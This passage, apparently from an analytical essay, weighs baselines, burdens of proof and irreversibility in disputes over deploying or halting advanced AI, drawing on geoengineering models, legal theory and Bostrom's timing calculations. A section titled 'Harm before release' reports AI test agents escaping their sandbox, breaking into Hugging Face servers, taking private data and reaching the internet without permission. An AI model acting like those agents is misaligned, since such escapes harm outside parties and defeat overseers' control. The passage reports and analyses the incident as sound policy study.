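The economist Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, was more worried than Armstrong about solar geoengineering. He cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which is cheap enough that one country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet for everyone. Weitzman calls such a country a free driver, in contrast to a free rider, which is economists' term for a country that waits for others to cut greenhouse gas emissions because cutting them is so expensive.

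The outcome depends on whether others can undo the cooling. If anyone can undo it at no cost, Weitzman expects "anarchy with an undefined outcome". He assumes that undoing it would be difficult, so in his model the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the whole world.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of cooling. The free driver imposes 4. Weitzman proposes treating each unit of excess cooling as three times as bad as a unit of shortfall, and with those weights the total loss is smallest at 1 unit. He proves that countries can reach this level by voting if it takes three quarters of the votes to increase the cooling but only one quarter to reduce it. In the example, 80% would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only 60% to go from 1 to 2.

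The rule makes it harder to act than to hold back, but only because Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is the worse mistake. He calls his choice of weights somewhat arbitrary and accepts that the reasoning could be reversed in some scenarios. A critic who wants a similar rule for AI would have to show that deploying a harmful system is worse than losing a good one.

### What happens when others can push back?

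In *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, Parker, Horton and Keith (2018) considered counter-geoengineering, which means undoing the cooling. A country might do this by neutralizing the particles or releasing something that warms the planet. They thought this ability might deter other countries from acting alone, but might also be politically destabilizing.

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, found that either could happen. In their main model, two countries prefer different temperatures. Each country's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and its preferred one, and the cost of cooling or warming grows with the square of the amount.

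Suppose that country A wants 3 degrees of cooling, country B wants 1 degree, and the temperature gap counts twice as heavily as the cost. If only cooling is possible, A cools by 2 degrees and B does nothing. If B can also warm the planet, A cools by 2.8 degrees and B warms by 1.2, for a net cooling of 1.6. B ends up closer to the temperature it wants, but the cost of warming outweighs that benefit. A is much worse off, and their combined losses rise by about three quarters. Heyen and his co-authors call this a climate clash. Bostrom and colleagues similarly warn that disagreeing agents might end up in "a costly tug-o-war". The table for developers and critics leaves out the losses from such a conflict, because it records only whether the system goes ahead.

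The prospect of a clash can also make A more willing to negotiate. Without counter-geoengineering, A has little reason to compromise when the two countries want very different temperatures. With it, A always prefers an agreement on a shared level of cooling to a clash, though B may refuse. They might also agree to a moratorium and neither cool nor warm the planet. Unless they disagree strongly, a moratorium can leave the two countries worse off in total than under the free driver.

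As the cost of pushing back becomes very high, B does less and less, and the result approaches Weitzman's free driver. This is like the row of the table where *q* is zero.

The parallel with AI is incomplete. The countries in this model know exactly how the technology works and disagree only about what they want, so comparing evidence would not bring them closer. Developers and critics disagree partly about facts, and evidence might persuade some of them. Countries can settle on any temperature between their two preferences, but there is no halfway point between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. The speed of AI development is easier to compromise on. If the two sides fought over speed, developers might spend more on security and lawyers while critics spent more on obstruction, and the pace might hardly change.

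### Threats between states

Governments are more likely than activists to have the power that critics have in the table at high values of *q*. Some governance researchers describe a "rival AI deployment problem", in which a state has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears for its own interests. The state can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten to interfere.

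The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that such threats could keep the peace. If every major power knew that rivals could disable its project, none would gain much by trying to dominate the others with AI.

A state that could reliably disable a rival's project would have a veto. A developer acting alone deploys a harmful system (*V* = −1) 15.9% of the time and a good one (*V* = +1) 84.1% of the time. If one rival has a veto, these figures fall to 2.5% and 70.8%. With three such rivals, the good system is deployed only about half the time. Such threats therefore protect well against harmful systems, but they block more good ones as more states become able to carry them out.

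States also care about their own security more than the common good. A government might disable a system to keep a rival from growing stronger, even if that system would benefit most of the world. The climate model fits this situation better than the Oxford one. Under that model, threats could lead either to an agreement or to a damaging fight.

Supporters of deterrence hope that nobody will have to carry out the threat. But the threat can deter a state only if the state believes an attack would work, and sabotage often only delays a project. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges without ending the country's nuclear programme. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its project or try to finish it sooner.

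Bad intelligence adds to the danger. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it had only a few. A similar mistake about AI could lead to an attack on a project years from completion. If several states were watching the same project, the unilateralist's curse would apply again, because the most alarmed state might attack first.

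*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every mental task, would create this danger even if nobody announced a policy of sabotage. People who want the United States to race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack before the leader finished, especially if the new system could stop the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. The rival might gamble that a limited cyberattack or conventional strike would not lead to nuclear war. A state could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, never found out about the project, or believed they could win the race.

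Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on a sudden jump in military power. If AI improves gradually, other states can probably keep up, and they have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this because they are criticizing the case for racing on its own assumptions. Gradual improvement would also weaken that case, since coming first would matter less.

On this view, states would rather all hold back than all race, and each would race only if it expected others to, so they need a way to check that nobody is cheating. Inspectors could monitor large data centres and the supply of advanced chips, but governments may refuse to let a rival look closely at valuable technology. An agreement on how to use a finished system would be even harder to enforce, because the owner could change its mind after deployment.

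Accepting the rival's deployment avoids these problems. The United States set a precedent in the 1940s when it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building nuclear weapons. But acceptance leaves the decision to the state that judges its own system most favourably, and that state may be wrong about whether the system is safe.

If other threatened states haven't attacked, that is weaker evidence against attacking than it would be in the Oxford model, because some may lack the means and others may be hoping another state will take the risk.

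## Which state of affairs counts as the status quo?

Describing deployment as a failure to prevent deployment changes who seems to be interfering, but not anyone's chances of getting their way. A laboratory that starts a training run on schedule can say it is carrying on as usual, while protesters can say the laboratory is about to change the world and they want to keep it as it is.

People in these disputes use at least five baselines for the status quo. Under each one, the party that departs from the baseline counts as the actor and so owes the others a justification.

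1. The world without the system. Everything else stays as it is today, and the actor is whoever adds the disputed system.
2. The course already under way. The actor is whoever diverts events from where they were heading.
3. The law. The actor is whoever goes beyond what the law allows them to do.
4. Consent. The actor is whoever imposes something on people who have not agreed to it.
5. Everyone standing down. Suppose every party stopped work and went home. The actor is whoever has to do something to bring about a different result.

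### Three disputes

| Baseline | Protesters blockade a laboratory that is about to start a training run | A regulator orders a company to withdraw a hosted model | Somebody tries to have released weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world without the system | The laboratory | The company | The developer who released them |
| The course already under way | The protesters | The regulator | The person seeking removal |
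| The law | The protesters, if the run is legal and the blockade is not | The company if it defies a valid order, the regulator if it exceeds its powers | The developer if the release was illegal, otherwise anyone who removes copies without authority |
| Consent | Both, unless somebody has asked the public | The company towards bystanders, the regulator towards users | The developer towards bystanders, the person seeking removal towards people who use the copies |
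| Everyone standing down | The laboratory | The company | The person seeking removal |

The developer is always the unilateral actor if the status quo is the world without the system, and whoever intervenes is always the unilateral actor if it is the course already under way. Anyone who adopts either baseline knows the answer before hearing about the case, which is convenient in an argument but should make other people suspicious.

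The status quo could mean the world without the system or the world that would result if everyone stood down. These are the same in disputes over a training run or a hosted model, but not over released weights. A training run needs chips, electricity and engineers for as long as it lasts, so if everyone stopped work there would be no new model. A hosted model would also stop once nobody looked after the servers. But released weights sit on other people's drives and would remain there without further effort from the developer. To remove them, somebody would have to find the copies and persuade or force each owner to delete them.

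If standing down is the baseline, the developer is the unilateral actor when it releases the weights, and anyone who then tries to remove them becomes the unilateral actor. This baseline favors whoever moves first, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

"The world without the system" describes the present only until the system is released. Once hospitals have used a model for a year, the world as it is includes the model, and anyone who wants to go back has to explain why last year should be the standard. Treating the course already under way as the status quo can also change who counts as departing from it. If a blockade has lasted a month and everyone expects it to continue, the police who clear it are the ones changing the expected course.

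The argument that a rival would go ahead anyway works only if the baseline is the race already under way, because if the baseline is everyone standing down, the rivals stop too. A laboratory and its critics can therefore agree about what every competitor will do and still disagree about whether it matters, if they use different baselines.

### Is deploying AGI an act of aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted in spring 2023, argues that ordinary people might reasonably see building AGI as a hostile act, even if the system did exactly what its makers wanted. To define the status quo, it relies mainly on the world without the system and on consent. The essay appeared just after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, discussed bombing data centres in Time magazine, which many readers thought outlandish.

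The argument begins with the risk of extinction. People may bet their own lives to get rich, but not everybody else's, and a good result would not excuse them. A stranger who drugs a short-sighted person in an alley and corrects their eyesight with a laser has wronged them even if the operation goes well, because the patient never had a choice.

The essay then argues that even a safe AGI would spread its makers' values, which might be those of a dictator, a company, or a kind person with blind spots. People have often risked their lives for a religion or a country, so some would fight to stop this, and some of the states that would feel threatened have nuclear weapons.

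To show how many people would object, the essay imagines that someone about to switch on a powerful AGI must first explain the plan to all eight billion people on Earth, one at a time. Each visitor may shoot the person to prevent it, without being punished. The essay suggests that the person would be dead before the hundredth visitor. Even if only about one visitor in 140 would shoot, the person would have roughly even odds of surviving the first 99 and about a one in a thousand chance of reaching the thousandth.

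But the same procession would be just as much of a problem for somebody about to press a button that ended AGI research forever. Some visitors would object because they hoped AGI would help their sick child, or help their country catch up with richer ones. The thought experiment shows that almost any decision of this size lacks universal consent, including a decision to stop. The essay partly accepts this when it says nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

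A commenter replied that the basic argument would also condemn industrialization, which changed the world without anyone being consulted. The commenter valued a liberal society, where anyone who obeys the law may make and sell new technologies, and thought that treating industrialization as aggression might have made things worse. The commenter also argued that one company's AGI would not necessarily impose its values on everybody, because a competitor could sell a system that did what its customers wanted, and customers would prefer it.

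The reply takes the law as its baseline but allows exceptions. Normally, a country that worries about a neighbour's new technology can adopt it too. But AGI might be too unreliable to trust with an army or a police force, in which case a careful country would do without it while a reckless one gained a large military advantage. The commenter accepts that building AGI in that situation is close to aggression, and that other countries may need to protect themselves early. Without this condition, nearly any invention could serve as a pretext for a preventive war.

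The author conceded that the essay had assumed whoever finished first would quickly control the world, and that a slower transition would be less dramatic. But the author still thought AGI differed from other technologies, because a tyrant with guns needs soldiers, who may lose faith in him and mutiny, while an army of obedient AGIs would not.

The two are closer than the word "aggression" suggests, because the commenter also sees a case for developing AGI more slowly. They disagree mostly about who bears the burden of proof. The commenter places it on the critics because technology in general has usually improved people's lives, but the two sides dispute whether AGI resembles the technologies behind that record. Another commenter doubted the record itself, since humanity may just have been lucky that nobody discovered a technology that would let a small group destroy the world.

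### Harm in both directions

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that when A harms B, restraining A harms A, so the choice is between two harms. Economists usually treated A as the one inflicting the harm and asked how to restrain A, which Coase thought was a mistake. In one of his cases, the noise and vibration of a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machines would have meant more medical care and fewer sweets, and Coase asked which was worth more.

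In his longer example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. Suppose it also earns the rancher $2. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he will not keep the third steer, because he would lose $1. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him between $2 and $3 to give it up, and he will accept. The law determines who pays whom, but as long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd is the same size either way.

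Coase admits that his starting point is arbitrary. If the farmer believes the rancher would otherwise keep three steers, he will pay up to $3 to reduce the herd to two. If he believes the rancher would keep four, he will pay up to $6. The rancher might even buy a steer he does not want to raise the farmer's payment.

Using the course already under way as the baseline for AI has a serious problem, because the laboratory sets its own schedule. A company that announces a release for March and then moves it to June seems to have given up three months, even if its engineers never expected to finish before June. Protesters can also exaggerate what they are giving up, by threatening a longer blockade than they could keep up.

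Coase's argument explains why both sides in a dispute about AI can truthfully say that the other would harm them. That doesn't mean they can bargain their way to a good result, as two neighbours might, because eight billion people cannot negotiate with a laboratory and nobody could compensate them after an extinction. *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost* argues that both Coase's admirers and his critics missed his call to compare real social arrangements. For AI, that might mean comparing a licensing scheme with unrestricted release followed by lawsuits, including what each would cost to run.

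Even where harm is reciprocal, people don't always weigh both losses. A mugger is worse off when his victim escapes, but nobody counts that against the victim, because the victim already owned the wallet. Coase himself says people need to know who has which rights before they can bargain. The law is the obvious place to look for those rights.

### Is the law neutral?

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the Court had chosen the wrong baseline. It treated the hours and wages that people agreed to under the common-law rules of property and contract as natural, so a labour law looked like interference and striking it down looked neutral. But judges had made those rules, which already affected how well each side could bargain.

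In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, David Bernstein disputes Sunstein's history. He challenges the claims that the judges saw the common law as part of nature, that they wanted to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court dropped *Lochner* once it saw that government inaction was the wrong baseline. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein praised Bernstein's article and agreed that his own had not been a work of legal history. But he still saw a close connection between the Court's narrow view of what states could regulate and its use of common law baselines. Sunstein's point about neutrality would hold even if Bernstein were right about what the judges had in mind.

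A country with no AI legislation still has many laws that apply to AI laboratories. These laws protect their data centres from trespassers, enforce their contracts, and limit what their investors can lose. When the police clear a blockade, the state takes the laboratory's side. A laboratory can therefore cite the law to show that it is within its rights, but not that the state has stayed out of the dispute.

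How much weight the law carries here depends on whether lawmakers considered the matter. Courts try people who blockade a laboratory under trespass rules that legislators wrote long before anyone could have built AGI. If a parliament had debated the danger and decided to allow training runs above a certain size, a laboratory could claim much more support from that decision. The law also varies between countries, so the same download can be legal in one and illegal in another.

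Still, the law has an advantage over the current course of AI development as the status quo. People who expect AI to cure cancer and people who expect it to kill everyone can agree in advance to obey laws made by a fair procedure, and neither side can change those laws alone.

### Threat or favour?

Baselines also affect whether people see a proposal as a threat or an offer. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick called a proposal a threat if it makes refusing worse than the "normal and expected" course of events, and an offer if it makes accepting better.

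But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, and who one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggests using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer never to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

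Suppose a laboratory tells a government it will delay a system by six months if the government passes a certain safety law. Compared with the expected release date, the delay is a favour. But someone who thinks the laboratory has no right to endanger the public hears a threat to release the system unless the law passes. Similarly, protesters who promise to lift a blockade once the laboratory publishes its safety tests may think they are making a generous offer. The laboratory believes it is entitled to use its own building, so it thinks they are extorting the tests.

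Nozick's rule works well for the slave because few people now dispute what morality requires of the owner. In the AI cases, people disagree about what morality requires partly because they disagree about how dangerous the system is. A public announcement also has millions of recipients, and a patient waiting for a cure may prefer a different course from a neighbour who fears extinction. Calling a proposal a threat therefore expresses the speaker's view of the system and cannot be evidence for that view.

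### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot thought that rescuers may leave one person to die if they are busy saving five others, but may not drive over a person in the road to reach the five. She distinguished starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events from letting an existing one run its course.

In those terms, a laboratory that trains a dangerous model starts a harmful sequence, and a company that hosts one keeps it going. A bystander who leaves released weights alone only allows the sequence to continue. The standing-down baseline excuses the developer the day after releasing the weights, but Foot's distinction doesn't, because the developer started the sequence, however long ago that was.

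The distinction can also count against critics. Jeff McMahan describes someone who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put in place. An enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy has killed the jumper, even though the fire and the fall were already under way. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the protection. Someone who withdraws their own help, when that help still depended on them, may only be letting a person die.

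Suppose a hosted model is keeping patients alive by designing their treatments. If the company shuts the model down, it may be withdrawing its own help, although it probably owes the patients some notice. A saboteur who shuts it down is closer to the enemy who takes the net. This somewhat supports the view that outsiders need a better reason than the owner does to stop a useful system.

Whether the laboratory or the saboteur is doing harm depends on whether the system is more like the net or more like the fire. A person who stops somebody else from starting a fire has done no harm. We can use the distinction between doing and allowing to show that both the laboratory and the saboteur are doing something, but we can't use it to show which of them is doing harm unless we know what the system would do.

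James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die mattered in itself. He compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do the same, finds the cousin already drowning, and watches. The second man seems just as wicked as the first. If Rachels is right, a developer can't defend leaving a dangerous model in circulation by saying that this requires no further action. Nor can critics defend a harmful delay by saying that the deaths were caused by disease.

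### Is the present pace the right one?

People may also favour the status quo simply because they are used to it. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this. If somebody thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. If they can't, they may have status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord had human intelligence in mind, because many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it.

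The test applies naturally to the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes slowing it down should say whether speeding it up would be good and, if not, why the present pace is best. That pace depends on how many chips factories can make, how much money investors will risk, and how hard companies compete, none of which has much to do with what is good for the world.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several reasons why the current value of something might be the best one. Evolution may have tuned it, as it tuned human body temperature, but nothing comparable has tuned the pace of AI. A better reason is that change may be expensive, since a slowdown would need inspectors and treaties and would leave costly data centres idle. Change may also have unforeseeable effects, such as handing the lead to a less careful country. But carrying on has unforeseeable effects too, particularly if the systems keep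 changing. Finally, one might give extra weight to people alive today, some of whom will die waiting for new medicines. That supports a faster pace rather than the present one.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who still defend the present value. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every 12 months, and Anna thinks both a faster and a slower pace would be worse. Then researchers discover a trick that cuts the interval to 6 months. Anna supports a law that doubles the time between models, restoring the old pace. A few years later the trick stops working, and with the law still in force, a new model comes out every 24 months. Should the government repeal the law?

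If Anna says no, she accepts the slower pace she first opposed, and her original objection was probably status quo bias. If she says yes, she needs a reason why 12 months is better than 24. Perhaps laboratories abroad ignore the law and would overtake the careful ones at home. Her argument then relies on a claim about foreign laboratories, which other people can check, and no longer on everyone being used to 12 months.

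The commenter who defended the liberal society passes the first test easily. A company can earn a lot by being faster than its rivals, but the world only gets the benefits a few months sooner, while laws and institutions have less time to adapt. So the commenter thinks a small improvement in how governments manage AI could justify a six-month delay, but only a catastrophic or irreversible danger could justify a ten-year one. On this reasoning, the best pace is somewhat slower than the present one. People who want to stop AGI entirely, or to build it as fast as possible, also pass, since neither group thinks the present pace is ideal.

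A version of the test also applies to people who want to freeze AI at its current level of ability. If more capable systems would be bad, would it be good to withdraw the ones people already use? Someone who says no might argue that people have had time to learn how today's systems behave but know much less about the next ones. That is a fair argument, but it is weaker if today's systems are too new for anyone to understand well.

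The result of Bostrom and Ord's test therefore depends on what one holds fixed. If it is the pace of AI development, people who want to carry on as planned have to justify their preference, but if it is the level of AI ability, people who want to stop have to justify theirs. The test is good at exposing preferences that have no reason behind them, but it can't be used to decide whether the pace or the level is the status quo.

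### Can a baseline be neutral about AI?

An observer could identify some of these baselines without knowing whether AI is good or bad, by predicting where events are heading or working out what would happen if everyone involved stopped acting. It is harder to explain why the party that departs from a baseline should carry a special burden. The reasons people give are usually about value. Critics say that humanity has at least survived so far without the system, which matters a great deal if the system is dangerous but rather less if it would protect people from other disasters. Developers say that progress has served people well, which matters only if this technology is like earlier ones.

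Law and consent come closer to being neutral, because their authority comes from how people made a decision rather than from what they decided. But they often don't settle what the status quo is, because few laws directly address whether anyone may build AGI, and nobody has asked most of the people it would affect.

So no baseline can do everything the two sides want from it. A law that a legislature passed after a real debate about AI would come closest, but it would bind only the people in one country.

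### Who has to prove what?

A burden of proof makes the choice of baseline more important. Suppose the actor must be 95% sure of being right. If the laboratory is the actor, it may deploy only if the chance that the system is good is above 95%. If the critic is the actor, the critic may stop the system only if that chance is below 5%. For any estimate between 5% and 95%, which probably includes most real disputes, the outcome depends only on the baseline.

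Lawyers have offered one principled way to place the burden. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They combine the right to life in human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not put off preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if the delay could have irreversible consequences. They accept that nobody knows the probability of extinction and that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires.

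If they are right, a government cannot excuse itself by saying that the danger is unproven. That would be a significant change, because laboratories and their supporters often point to the uncertainty. But the duty falls on states, so it doesn't permit private citizens to blockade or sabotage anything. As Druzin and colleagues describe it, the principle calls for extreme caution about an innovation that might do serious harm, so it takes the world without the innovation as its baseline. A ban can also do irreversible harm, for example if it delays a life-saving vaccine and people die as a result.

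Another approach sets the burden of proof by the stakes, regardless of who the actor is. Let *H* be the damage if a harmful system is deployed and *B* the loss if a good one is not. Deploying is better than holding back whenever the chance that the system is good exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If deploying a harmful system is ten times as bad, it is about 91%. A critic with the power to stop the system should use the same threshold, which in the second case means stopping it whenever the chance that it is harmful is above about 9%.

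This rule gives both sides the same answer whatever they call the status quo. They would still have to agree on *H* and *B*, which depend on AI's value, but arguing about that value directly is more useful than arguing about who started it.

There is also a practical reason to ask more of the laboratory, whether or not AI is good. Before a release, the laboratory has the model, the test results and the staff who ran the tests, while outsiders have almost nothing. Whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it. By the same rule, people who plan a blockade should have to explain what they expect it to achieve and whom it might hurt, because they know their own plans best. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test the model, so this reason to ask more of the laboratory becomes much weaker.

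## Which is harder to undo, a deployment or a halt?

Even if an AI lab and its critics can't agree on what counts as the status quo, they might still agree that whoever is about to take an irreversible step should hold off, because whether a step can be undone doesn't depend on the baseline. For example, a town can't get an old church back after demolishing it, but if it leaves the church standing, it can still demolish it next year.

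A laboratory that waits can deploy later, so critics of the laboratories usually expect this rule to favour their side. But waiting also has drawbacks, and a halt may be harder to lift than it first seemed.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that postponing an irreversible project can be worth it even if the project looks worthwhile on average. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. People who wait to find out can choose the better use. Economists call the gain from keeping the choice open "option value", or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics.

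Suppose a lab has built a system that is good with probability 0.9 and harmful with probability 0.1. Deploying it is worth +10 if it is good and −60 if it is harmful, so the expected value of deploying now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. Never deploying is worth 0, so deployment looks justified.

Now suppose that waiting one period loses *c* in value but reveals which kind of system it is. The laboratory could then deploy a good system and shelve a harmful one, for an average of 9 − *c*. Waiting is better than deploying now whenever *c* is below 6, the expected loss it avoids.

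But there may be a chance *r* that nobody ever lifts the halt. Waiting then yields (1 − *r*) × 9 − *c*. If *c* is 1, waiting is better only if *r* is below about 0.56.

In the dispute about AI, the 10 stands for the benefits of a safe system, such as new medicines, and the 60 for the damage a dangerous one would do. The probabilities express how confident people are in the system before the wait. The cost *c* includes the deaths of people who needed those medicines sooner, and *r* is the chance that a temporary halt becomes a permanent ban. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm were 600 instead of 60, deploying now would lose 51 on average, and waiting would be better than abandoning the system as long as *r* was below about 0.89.

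Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something about the system in the meantime. If they detected a harmful system only half the time, waiting would yield 6 − *c*, and with *c* = 1 the limit on *r* would fall to a third. If they learned nothing, as in a pause when nobody studies the system, waiting would have no option value and would yield 3 − *c*, which is always worse than deploying now.

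A rival can also take the option away. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that enough uncertainty can lead competitors to delay together, which economists call a "sleeping patent" equilibrium, but only if the value of waiting outweighs each competitor's fear of coming second. In the example with *c* = 1 and *r* = 0, waiting is still better for the world unless a rival is more than 83% likely to deploy the same system during the wait.

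### A halt can end, but its losses are permanent

Irreversibility can be a reason for caution or against it. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds, one that favours delaying regulation and one that favours acting early. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the money if the smoke turns out to be less harmful than people thought, which is a reason to delay requiring the equipment. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, which is a reason to limit them early. Both reasons become stronger when people are very uncertain and expect to learn quickly.

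A halt to AI development has a similar problem. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses. People could have ended that delay at any time, and eventually they did, but that didn't help those who had already died.

A decision can be reversible even when the losses it causes are permanent. The argument for waiting requires only that the decision be reversible, but *c* must include any permanent losses.

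### Degrees of reversibility

Both deployments and halts vary in how easily people can undo them.

| Step | What it takes to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing a training run | Starting the run | Lost time |
| Banning a kind of system | Repealing the law | Lost time, and engineers who have moved to other work |
| Testing a model inside a laboratory | Stopping the test and locking up the weights | Damage the model did outside |
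| Hosting a model for customers | Turning it off | Damage so far, and competitors' models trained on its answers |
| Releasing a model's weights | Finding and deleting every copy | Probably some copies |
| Losing control of a system far more capable than people | Possibly nothing would work | Whatever the system has done |

A laboratory that hosts a model can release the weights later, but it cannot then go back to being the only host. If hosting and releasing would bring similar benefits, hosting first keeps more options open.

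A delay before releasing weights can also give people time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which defenders, such as people who protect computer networks, may put a system to use before everyone else gets it. If this takes them six months on average, the formula gives a 39% chance that they are ready after three months, 63% after six and 86% after a year. The model also counts harm that builds up before the release, so a longer wait is not necessarily safer.

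### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit computer security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

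The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, published a separate investigation of how the agents behaved.

OpenAI could stop the tests and quarantine the model's weights, which would have been impossible if it had published them. But agents running another OpenAI model had copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset would not remove any copies other people had made.

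OpenAI's control over the model was also useless until somebody noticed the problem. The agents started breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach the next day. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

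The worked example assumes that nothing bad happens while people wait and learn. If testing causes an expected loss of 2, waiting yields 7 − *c* instead of 9 − *c*. This still beats deploying now if *c* is below 4, so the incident is not a good argument for skipping tests. But it shows that testing can harm outsiders who never agreed to it, and that a pause covering only public releases would not have protected Hugging Face.

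### What does delay cost?

Bostrom, who helped introduce the unilateralist's curse, has also argued in detail against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

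His calculation counts only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give them the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

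This compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait until the system is safer. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from launching today, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces it. People's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). Expected years of life are then highest after a delay of:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

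If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk from launching today | Best delay if the risk falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year | If it falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The percentages are proportional reductions, so a 20% risk that falls 10% in a year drops to 18%. Very slow progress can favour launching immediately because waiting achieves little. For example, if a 20% risk falls only 1% a year, the best delay under the formula is zero.

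The model's estimate of the harm from a short delay is probably too high. It is based on a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, derived from 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if an earlier launch would have saved all of them, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

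In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about apart from their own well-being. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A patient normally chooses whether to have surgery, but here a few developers would be choosing for everybody. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

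Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He considers it one part of a more complicated ethics.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of deploying AGI with the risk that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. If the risk of another catastrophe were 0.1% a year, another year of safety work would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take.

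### Could a halt become permanent?

Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into what he calls a "permaban". People may keep putting off a frightening step, and those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, even though sick and elderly people would rather take the risk now. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide powers over timing.

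Some kinds of halt are more likely to become permanent than others. If the leading laboratory pauses voluntarily, the pause loses most of its effect once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it follows a political campaign that makes superintelligence shameful to support. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would stop AI development everywhere, which would make it effective but also the most likely to become permanent.

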